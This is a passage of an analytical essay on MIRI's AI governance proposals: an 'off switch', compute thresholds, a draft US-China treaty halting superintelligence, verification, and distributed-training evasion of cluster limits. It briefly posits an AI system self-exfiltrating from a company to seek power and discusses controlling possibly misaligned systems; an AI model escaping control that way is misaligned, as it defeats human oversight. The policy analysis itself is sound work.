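Barnett and Scher admit that plans for an off switch lacked a concrete goal, and they make its detailed design one of their most important research questions. The authority in charge of the switch might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. They ask what the smallest useful version would be and suggest one that works only inside the United States. They also want several levels, so that a government could stop one kind of activity, or pause for a limited time, without shutting everything down.

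The bare ability to stop is "uncontroversial", but the measures needed to build it are less so. A country that sees no need for a halt would still have to accept inspectors and let outsiders know where its chips are. Two months later the team described measures of this kind as a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", but argued that governments would need far more invasive ones if they waited until dangerous systems were in use. The agenda argues that a treaty with the same rules for everyone is less likely to lead to dictatorship than one country imposing control after winning a race. That is plausible, but it supports a treaty only over other ways of stopping AI, and it will not persuade someone who doubts that anybody needs to stop.

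Barnett and Scher cite as precedents the convention banning biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They concede that the usual examples involve technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful up to the point where development has to stop. Data centres also have many harmless uses, which makes dangerous work harder to single out.

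### From a short pause to a long moratorium

The agenda divides a halt into three stages. The first is to contain an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company and trying to gain power, and countries could skip this stage if they acted before an emergency. A system confined to data centres is fairly easy to switch off, but one that has spread to personal computers may be impossible to remove. The team later listed last resorts for further study, including cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

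A short pause, lasting months or years, would follow. If American companies were far enough ahead, the United States could stop alone and use its lead to negotiate. Barnett and Scher think this would also show other countries that it took the danger seriously, because it would be giving something up. If the lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time. Barnett and Scher therefore have a reason to want frontier AI concentrated in the United States, and they ask how to bring that about, for example through subsidies for American AI. They acknowledge that some of these steps could speed up AI development. China might also reasonably see them as the start of a national project.

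Governments would use the pause to build what a longer stop requires. They would agree on what is forbidden, set up inspections, decide how to respond to violations and create institutions to do all this. They would also have to keep chips and dangerous methods from spreading in the meantime, since the spread of either could make a longer stop impossible.

The long moratorium would have to be worldwide and could last "years, decades, or centuries". It would need to survive changes of government, and the agenda says it must be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later. People could still use narrow AI in fields like medicine, and the list of permitted activities would grow as understanding improved. An international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN might eventually develop advanced AI, slowly and under tight security. Governments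 would lift the moratorium once they had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher know of no way to reach that confidence, even in theory, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

### What each plan would need

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) takes up the questions about the off switch and lists 35 measures. They cover finding chips, controlling their manufacture, monitoring their use, monitoring developers in other ways, limiting the spread of models and methods, and restricting research. The paper rates the readiness of 15 measures as "high", meaning they face no technological obstacle. Twelve are "medium" and need significant work, and eight are "low" and have no working prototype.

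Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and closing chip factories all get the top grade, while location tracking built into chips gets the lowest. Scher and Thiergart had called remote location checks highly feasible the year before, but they were judging whether engineers could build such a system within a few years, and nobody had built one yet. The grades also leave out politics. Keeping track of individual researchers scores "high", though many democracies would find it harder to accept than a new kind of chip.

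The paper's main table shows which measures each of five plans requires, may require or would benefit from. The team devised two of the plans. The others are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, and *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Plan | How it would prevent dangerous AI | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | After serious harm, governments contain the emergency and then limit computation worldwide | Monitoring of chips, bans on some research, secure weights, limits on releasing models |
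| Chip Production Moratorium | Countries stop making new AI chips | Closing or watching chip factories, which rivals can check for themselves |
| A Narrow Path | National laws and a treaty prevent superintelligence for 20 years | Licences based on training thresholds, bans on abilities such as self-improvement, safety justifications |
| Keep the Future Human | Governments cap the computation used to create AI systems | Controls built into chips, and stricter liability for general, autonomous systems |
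| Superintelligence Strategy | Countries deter one another with threats of sabotage | Export controls, secure weights and secure algorithmic secrets |

Barnett and colleagues found that every plan needs substantial control over computing power, through tracking, monitoring or limits on manufacture. Most also need better security and restrictions on releasing models, and most depend on some technology that is not ready. So governments can do a lot of useful preparation before they choose a plan, which supports building the off switch first. They warn that without significant effort soon, stopping later will be difficult even if governments want to.

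The chip moratorium is the simplest of the five. Governments would not need to know what any chip is doing, only that nobody is making new ones. Its success depends on an early start, because forecasts at the time had the supply of AI computing power growing tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. The paper suggests that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without control over existing chips or a ban on research into better methods. That is hard to square with the team's usual figure for such research. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then after ten years the same chips can do what once took

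$$3^{10} \approx 59{,}000$$

times as many. The claim could be true only if a shortage of chips also made research much slower.

### Would a shortage of chips slow research?

Barnett examined this question in another paper for the same July 2025 workshop, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Researchers need computing power for their experiments, so limiting it might slow the discovery of methods that would later get around the limit. Barnett studied 36 innovations in pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. All were used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, leading open models whose makers had published how they built them.

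For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them all in a little over a day.

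Nine of the innovations used almost no computation. Most of these produce mathematically identical results more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. One method of splitting a model across machines used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a strict cap. Capping total computation at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting a researcher to eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

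The two caps block largely different innovations, however. A cap on total computation blocks new designs that researchers have to test by training models, while a cap on hardware blocks methods for using many chips at once. According to the figures in the paper's appendix, both together would have blocked roughly 60% of the list, which is still far from stopping research.

Strict caps may work better in future. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the total used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware requirements roughly doubled each year. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and the median total, excluding innovations that use almost no computation, would be $10^{24}$ FLOP. Caps at that level might slow progress while remaining 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models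 in 2025.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The original papers usually leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research probably used more computation than Barnett counted. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would run smaller experiments, drop bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. The sample also excludes the secret methods of companies like OpenAI and everything done after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind newer reasoning models. Counting innovations also gives the transformer the same weight as a technique for removing duplicate lines of text, so half the innovations could account for much more or much less than half the progress.

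Even so, the result undermines any off switch that controls only chips. Barnett thinks governments have some power over algorithmic progress, but expects them to need tools besides chip controls, such as laws. The *Technical Requirements* paper lists some candidates: bans on particular lines of research, surveillance of researchers' computers, and rules that stop AI models from helping with forbidden work. These are more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify.

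Barnett also infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for the experiments. Such controls, which the team had supported two months earlier, can still limit the size of a rival's training runs.

### Whether the switch brings a halt closer

The off switch connects the team's modest advice to MIRI's demand for a halt much more clearly than the 2024 letters did. Barnett and Scher ask which light-touch policies would make an off switch easier to build later. Their examples include export controls and reporting requirements, both of which the team had recommended to the US government. They also say that they want a halt and that lesser measures leave an unacceptable risk. This meets MIRI's standard of candour, which the letter to NIST on misuse did not meet.

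As a hedge, the agenda also devotes many pages to making a national project slightly safer, for example by preparing safety research for AI systems to carry out, or by aiming at one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher do not endorse such a project, but they think the government may well start one. Much of this work is meant to help the project's leaders notice the danger and switch to a halt. Barnett and Scher are less enthusiastic about improving the other scenarios because they do not expect it to reduce the risk much.

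An obvious objection is that governments may build the switch and never use it. Suppose the chance that they build it in time is $b$, and the chance that they then use it in time is $u$. The chance of a halt by this route is

$$P(\text{halt}) = b \times u$$

If the chance of building the switch, $b$, is 40% and the chance of using it once built, $u$, is 25%, the chance of a halt is 10%. Asking only for the capacity to stop should raise $b$, since people who disagree about extinction can support it. But their disagreement remains, so a government that built the switch to fight terrorism may see no reason to stop the whole field over misalignment. Having a switch could also make leaders bolder, if they believe they can always stop later. A switch makes stopping more likely mainly through trust, because a government that can verify its rivals' compliance loses one of its best reasons for refusing.

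The agenda does not answer this objection directly. It asks when someone should press the switch, how to balance false alarms against missed warnings, and how to build agreement on red lines beforehand. It also warns that if this happens too late, "humanity loses". These are the right questions, but whoever controls the switch will probably rely partly on safety tests to answer them, and those tests have the limits that Barnett and Thiergart described in 2024. An off switch that governments plan to use at the last safe moment is much less valuable if nobody can tell when that moment is.

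Barnett and Scher argue in partial defence that the same infrastructure would reduce other risks even if no halt followed. That is little consolation to someone who expects superintelligence to cause extinction. Building the off switch first postpones the decision MIRI most wants governments to make, and the case for accepting the delay is that governments were not about to make it anyway.

MIRI's leaders share that view of the politics, so the agenda's low estimate of current political support doesn't indicate a split. Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will for an agreement to stop advancing frontier AI was missing and that countries should first build the capability to stop, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Barnett and Scher also list among their most important assumptions that countries can eventually reach enough agreement for a long halt.

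Calls for a halt continued that November, when *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed a treaty under which countries would stop dangerous advances outright. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda calls a global halt "the only sufficient response" and recommends starting with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

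## The draft international agreement of November 2025

Barnett and Scher had admitted in their research agenda that plans for an off switch lacked a concrete goal. Six months later, on November 18, 2025, they published a draft international agreement to serve as that goal. They wrote its fifteen articles with Abecassis and a fourth member of the team, Brian Abeyta, and added notes on their reasons and on historical precedents. Scher and colleagues describe it as an attempt to detail the agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares call for in their book. Within eight days, MIRI published four follow-up posts that explained the training limits, compared the agreement to wartime alliances and answered two common objections.

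Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), while people keep using the AI they already have. AI improves when developers use more computation and when researchers find better methods, so the agreement restricts both. It defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the agreement presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

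In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the agreement, a member of the team asked whether a treaty would prevent the feared outcome and whether countries could verify each other's compliance. The need for verification explains much of the draft, including what it limits.

### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues set four main limits, three on computation and one on the size of a cluster.

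| Limit | What it does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | Larger training runs need approval in advance and are open to monitoring | Hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models trained at this scale have seemed harmless |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | Nobody may train an existing model further than this | People can already download many powerful models, so governments can't stop their use but can stop large modifications |
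| $10^{24}$ FLOP | Nobody may train a new model above this | It is below the level at which the authors expect danger from 2025 methods, with some margin |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | Few individuals own that many chips, and training a forbidden model on them would take years |

The ban on new models starts surprisingly low, at $10^{24}$ FLOP, which costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took three times as much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Biden's executive order set a threshold a hundred times higher, at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and only required developers to report runs above it. In 2024, the team had called that threshold adequate for the moment.

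The draft agreement limits the computation used to train AI systems, although Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what the systems can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a system can do only after training it, which might be too late, whereas they can estimate the computation before they start and outsiders can check it. Computation is only a rough guide to ability. Formulas called scaling laws use the amount of training computation to predict how well a model will guess text, but they assume that methods and data stay the same, and nobody has a reliable way to forecast real abilities from that prediction.

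The choice of numbers is therefore a gamble, as MIRI openly says. The world would be betting that $10^{24}$ FLOP is too little to build ASI with the methods that existed before the agreement, and that no illegal research done afterwards makes $10^{22}$ FLOP enough. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the sensible response is to brake hard. The comparison supports a low limit for those who accept that the danger is real, but it doesn't show whether the limit should be $10^{23}$ or $10^{25}$. MIRI isn't committed to the particular numbers. It left a margin partly because it imagined the agreement taking effect a year or two later, when better methods would get more out of the same computation.

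A developer planning a training run of between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an official whitelist. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw something worrying. These rules would affect ordinary researchers. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster could reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week, and an American professor planning a slightly longer run would need written approval from Chinese as well as American inspectors.

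### How long the largest unmonitored cluster would take

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to make the ban on large training runs hard to evade. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the time that a cluster needs to reach a total of $C$ FLOP:

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times P \times u}$$

Scher and colleagues assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which take less work to multiply than the usual 16-bit ones. An H100's peak speed is then about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them reach the limit for new models in

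$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 730\ \text{days}$$

Two years is an unusually long training run, and somebody might notice it. With 16-bit numbers it would take four.

The same calculation is less reassuring for models that already exist. The owner of such a cluster could download a powerful model and exceed the $10^{23}$ FLOP limit on further training in 73 days, without ever owning enough chips to need monitoring. MIRI also concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. For existing models, the agreement therefore depends much more on people obeying the law than it does for new ones.

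Larger clusters reach the limits very quickly, which is why Scher and colleagues want governments to register the biggest first.

| H100-equivalents | Time to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
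| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

This schedule comes from an appendix and does not quite match the agreement itself, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The appendix's schedule is probably more realistic for small clusters.

Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is if it accepted inspectors and cameras, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a monitored facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Factories would have to stop making AI chips unless inspectors could follow each one from production to a declared data centre. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to turn it off. As a precedent for continuous inspection of private businesses, Scher and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator,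 which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

### Research restrictions and permitted uses

Better methods would gradually weaken the training limits, but Scher and colleagues worry especially about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning, as could a new kind of AI that needs few chips.

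The agreement would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips, better ways to make them, and distributed training that could escape monitoring. A division of the governing body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would supervise, and "banned" research, which nobody could do. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Verifying compliance is difficult, and the team had no settled method for it in 2025.

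Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative here. Their main precedent is the American law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in private. It is uncertain whether that law violates freedom of speech, and the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question. Forbidden research is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons, since a better way to train a medical model may improve general models too. The draft gives a few categories and lets officials decide where the boundary lies, which would give them a lot of power over an entire science.

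Much AI use and development would stay legal. People could keep using every model from before the agreement, including those far above the new limits. They could train small models without permission and develop AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery or robotics. The governing body could also make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

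### Who decides, and who may use force

The agreement has an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and acts only when both agree. Scher and colleagues kept it small so that it could change the rules quickly and because no agreement would work without these two countries. A Coalition Technical Body maintains the thresholds, definitions and whitelist. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other countries can recommend amendments but have no vote on them unless they gain a seat on the council.

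The need for consensus creates a serious gap in inspections. A country that suspects a secret site elsewhere can request a challenge inspection, and if the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council approves only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence services, which are expected under the agreement to investigate independently and would receive everything the technical body learns.

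The draft agreement backs its inspections with the threat of force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build ASI, any member may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, a member must try measures like sanctions first. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression, but a country that never joined is not bound by that promise and might well regard a strike as the start of a war.

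Similar agreements often leave force out of the text. Scher and colleagues included it because they think clear threats deter better and because writing them down allows the agreement to limit them.

A country that wants to leave the agreement must give a year's notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues found no withdrawal rules this strict in earlier treaties. They point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Even with these rules, it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its chips just after deciding it could no longer trust the other. The paper mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but the draft does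 not require them.

### Technically sufficient, without the political will

In their abstract, Scher and colleagues say that the proposal would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". They add that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

The verification plan requires governments to accept foreign inspectors, share intelligence and threaten rivals with force, which they would do only if they were already very afraid of ASI. So the claim is that the plan would work for leaders who shared much of MIRI's view of the danger. Scher and colleagues are also more cautious in the rest of the paper than in the abstract, writing that the agreement might fail in many ways and that the success of its safeguards is hard to predict.

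The word "today" also matters because the inspections needed depend on what existing models can do. In August 2025, existing AI systems did not seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on catching new training. If models can do this research themselves, inspectors also have to monitor what people use them for, which is much more intrusive. The paper by Scher and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 with both judgements still in its abstract. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The claim of technical sufficiency is therefore harder to defend for late 2026 than for 2025.

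The authors expect political will to grow as leaders come to understand the risk. Abecassis's *The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) lists seven alliances between rivals who faced a common enemy, including the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. It describes a future in which one of the two powers is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Abecassis admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the threat from ASI is less clear than an invading army and doesn't come from outside. This difference is major, because Churchill did not have to persuade Stalin that Germany was dangerous, and few people in Moscow expected to profit from a German victory the way many people expect to profit from AI.

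Scher and colleagues argue to governments that even a 10% chance of extinction, which they describe as a common view among experts, is far more risk than any other industry may impose. Governments can accept this argument without sharing MIRI's view that extinction is likely, which makes the proposal easier to support but weakens the argument for a very long halt. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They also acknowledge drawbacks to a halt, including lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Someone who believes the 10% figure could therefore reasonably prefer the shorter pause. Scher and colleagues respond to the worry about authoritarian abuse by arguing that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

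An appendix describes how governments might reach the agreement. The United States and China would begin by jointly declaring that they will not be first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids, and would start tracking chips. Later they would exchange confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. Then they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The appendix presents this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Another appendix recommends immediate steps, several of which, such as tracking chips and giving the government better information about frontier AI, repeat the team's advice to Washington.

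### Secret projects

Scher and colleagues take seriously the objection that China or the United States would sign the agreement and then cheat. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

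One member of the team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even the low end of that range is a lot. At the speed assumed above, a government that hid 10,000 chips and used them for a year could perform

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is 300 times the limit and close to the largest training runs of 2025. The agreement would make such a project harder, but its chip controls could not rule it out. The world would have to hope that ASI is out of reach even for a violator with several hundred times the legal amount of computation, which is a bigger gamble than the one MIRI describes.

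The Technical Governance Team replies that a secret project would need more than chips. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and foreign governments would notice if many of them disappeared. Any of them could also report the project and claim asylum. The project would struggle to replace broken chips because inspectors would be tracking new ones, and it could not test new methods in large runs at monitored data centres without revealing those methods. If anyone found the project, other countries could destroy it.

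Together, these obstacles would probably stop most attempts. They are weakest against a government that hides its chips before the agreement takes effect, already has a good model and needs only a small, loyal team. But such a government would also need to believe that it could control what it built, and leaders frightened enough to sign the agreement might not believe that.

### Countries that do not join

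A country outside the agreement could also build ASI while the members hold back. MIRI describes several lesser problems that non-members could cause. Researchers might move to a non-member country, members might secretly send forbidden work there, and companies there might undercut competitors bound by the rules. Firms in that country would then lobby against joining.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer countries would get technical help. Countries that refused to join could lose access to AI chips and to export markets for their AI services. The threat to withhold chips is the most convincing of these incentives because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print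 them. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, nobody else could produce comparable hardware for a long time, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete.

The agreement also forbids citizens of member countries from helping with banned research anywhere, so a scientist who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. If these measures failed, the coalition could turn to sabotage and finally to military force.

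Experience with nuclear weapons is less encouraging than MIRI suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is usually considered a success, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. MIRI wants this agreement to have at least as much support as that treaty, but the treaty's success rate would be inadequate here because a single failure could kill everyone. One advantage is that AI chips come from far fewer places than uranium does. MIRI accepts that researchers in a country with few chips could eventually make up for the shortage with better methods, though it expects this to take many years.

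### How the halt would end

Some people who want governments to control the AI race still object to this agreement because it has no real plan for ending the halt.

Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for ASI. Governments would also need strong safeguards against misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. None of these conditions appears in the agreement's fifteen articles. The agreement has unlimited duration, a review conference every three years, and a council that can change the rules by consensus. It leaves open who would solve the alignment problem during the halt and how.

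The critics' main worry is that the halt could last longer because it slows alignment research. Alignment researchers learn from experiments on capable models and increasingly use such models as assistants, and the agreement would ban improving them. The agreement might also collapse, and critics who have run war games of similar agreements say these often break down. If that happened after twenty years with little progress on alignment, the race would resume and the world would not be much safer.

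Under their alternative, known as Plan A, governments would first get control of the race, much as in MIRI's draft, but would then let AI become more capable, slowly and under supervision. Developers could continue as long as they showed they could control each system even if it were misaligned, and they would use these systems for safety research.

The most detailed version is the 2026 scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the earlier scenario "AI 2027". The new scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also covers a longer halt, called Plan S, as an alternative. In the discussion that followed, one of its authors said Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. The two groups are close enough that Daniel Kokotajlo, who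 co-wrote "AI 2040", commented on drafts of MIRI's agreement.

Defenders of the halt reply that MIRI's draft can do most of what Plan A does. The council could authorise a large training run if safety researchers needed one, and it could relax the limits if developers produced convincing safety cases. They argue that a more detailed exit plan written now would be guesswork. A supporter of Plan A answered that a council that starts approving development is carrying out Plan A. That seems right, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon to resume development and on what evidence.

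The answer depends largely on whether AI can safely help with alignment. Scher and colleagues think that early human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, while systems capable enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use. Those systems might also be neither aligned nor controllable, and it would be hard to be sure that they were either. Supporters of Plan A think there is probably a range in between where an AI system can do valuable research and people can still contain it. They do not claim to be certain, and they would fall back on a longer pause if the plan didn't work. Neither side has decisive evidence, but the limits of testing that Barnett and Thiergart described count against Plan A, because developers would have to show repeatedly that a stronger system was still under control.

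The plans also differ on secrecy. MIRI's agreement would make it illegal to share banned research, whereas Kokotajlo wants AI research to be public. One critic of "AI 2040" objected that controls on data centres won't protect anyone if researchers keep publishing better methods. A defender called this overstated, because the plan includes significant efforts to slow such progress. Open research also lets outsiders check safety claims. If research were secret and only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient way to build ASI, each could use it without the other finding out.

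MIRI's proposed halt would give governments more time, which is an advantage if they can find a good use for it. One participant in the discussion wanted to use a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment. An "AI 2040" author answered that doing this for the whole population would take at least forty years. Wartime alliances usually end much sooner. The longest of the seven on MIRI's list, the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists, held for ten years before their civil war resumed. Abecassis says that the halt is meant to be temporary and points out that the Allies planned the post-war economy while they were still fighting. But the Allies had a fairly good idea of how the war would end, and nobody yet has a comparable idea of how alignment will be solved.

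Someone who thinks alignment might take forty years can't regard ten years of supervised progress as safer than a forty-year prohibition just because the shorter plan is more likely to last until its deadline.

### The draft and MIRI's public demand

MIRI and others have called for what Abecassis describes as "an immediate and decisive halt to pushing the frontier of general AI capabilities". Most of the comparison below uses Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, which gave the most specific version of that demand.

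| Subject | MIRI's public demand | Draft agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | Stop advancing it, worldwide | Ban new training even somewhat below the 2025 frontier | Stricter |
| Research | Not on the 2023 list | Ban or supervise work on better general methods and AI chips | Stricter |
| Duration | Indefinite, until ASI can be safe | Unlimited, with the same aim | Same |
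| Start | Immediate | Possibly after several preparatory stages | Milder |
| Large clusters | Shut them down | Let them run existing models under monitoring | Milder |
| Chips | Track every one sold | Track all new ones and register larger clusters | Nearly the same |
| Training limit | Lower it as methods improve | Let officials lower or raise it, with exceptions | Milder |
| Governments and militaries | No exceptions | Same limits, but less intrusive checks at sensitive sites | Slightly milder |
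| Enforcement | Air strikes if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war | Military force as a last resort, with conditions | Same in principle |

The limits on research follow from Barnett's finding that chip controls alone would not stop the discovery of better methods. Anyone who supports the 2023 demand and accepts that finding has good reason to support the research limits too.

The most important concession is to let large clusters keep running. This makes the halt much cheaper, because companies can go on selling their existing AI services. But it also means that a country that broke the agreement would have its chips ready, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the members had dismantled their chips and factories. Scher and colleagues say they tried to balance political viability against effectiveness and may not have found the best balance. They therefore softened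 part of the 2023 programme for political reasons, which is one sign that their view of feasible policy may differ from that of MIRI's leaders.

MIRI's leaders had already softened their own position, which by then was that people should keep using existing AI during a halt. Soares and Bourgon both commented on drafts of the agreement, and in May 2026 MIRI published its own summary to promote it. The concessions concern how a halt would work, and none of them lets companies continue the race in a milder form. The agreement also sets the limit on training compute for new models below what DeepSeek had already used, which suggests that its drafters did not doubt the need for a halt.

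## Engineering work on verification in 2026

The November 2025 draft agreement relied on inspectors being able to do several things that nobody had yet shown how to do. They would have to detect a forbidden training run split among many small sites and check that scientists had given up forbidden research. They would also have to tell, without learning a rival's secrets, whether a chip in its data centre was training a model or only running one. Between late May and the end of June 2026, the team published five papers on these problems. MIRI announced them in a newsletter, where it also urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

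### Training spread over many small sites

Under the draft, owners must register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A developer might stay within that limit by putting 16 chips in each of many buildings and linking them over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how much training a developer could do this way.

The DiLoCo family of methods avoids most of the traffic that chips normally exchange during training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites compress their changes, share and average them, and continue from the result. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments, in which the changes are compressed about 150-fold and the evader has a connection of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American household's download speed.

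The evader also gets about two years. That limit comes from the research group Epoch AI, which observed that a very long training run makes no sense while technology is improving, because a run that starts later on better hardware will overtake it. The longest sensible run, in years, is

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending (each the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). At recent rates, $T$ is about four and a half months. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that under the agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives 740 days. So a halt that works gives cheats more time, because nobody is about to overtake them.

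Some of the computation is wasted because copies that train separately diverge, and because a model small enough to fit in one small site's memory can't make good use of a very long run. The last column of the table shows how much computation one well-planned run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

| Training computation reached (FLOP) | Comparable to | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent at one site (FLOP) |
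|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | The draft's ban on new models | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ | The threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | The threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

The first row is the most damaging to the draft agreement and the best supported. It requires only two sites, and Scher and colleagues had already worked out that a single cluster at the limit would reach the same amount of computation in about two years. The largest real training run with these methods, which produced a model called Covenant-72B, used about half as much. The lower rows are much more speculative, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.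 Returns also fall steeply, with the setup in the last row costing over 120 times as much as the one in the second row for about three times as much useful computation. Rahman thinks the penalty for small models is too harsh in moderate cases, because developers like small models that are cheap to run, but the model in the last row would be overtrained by a factor of 51.

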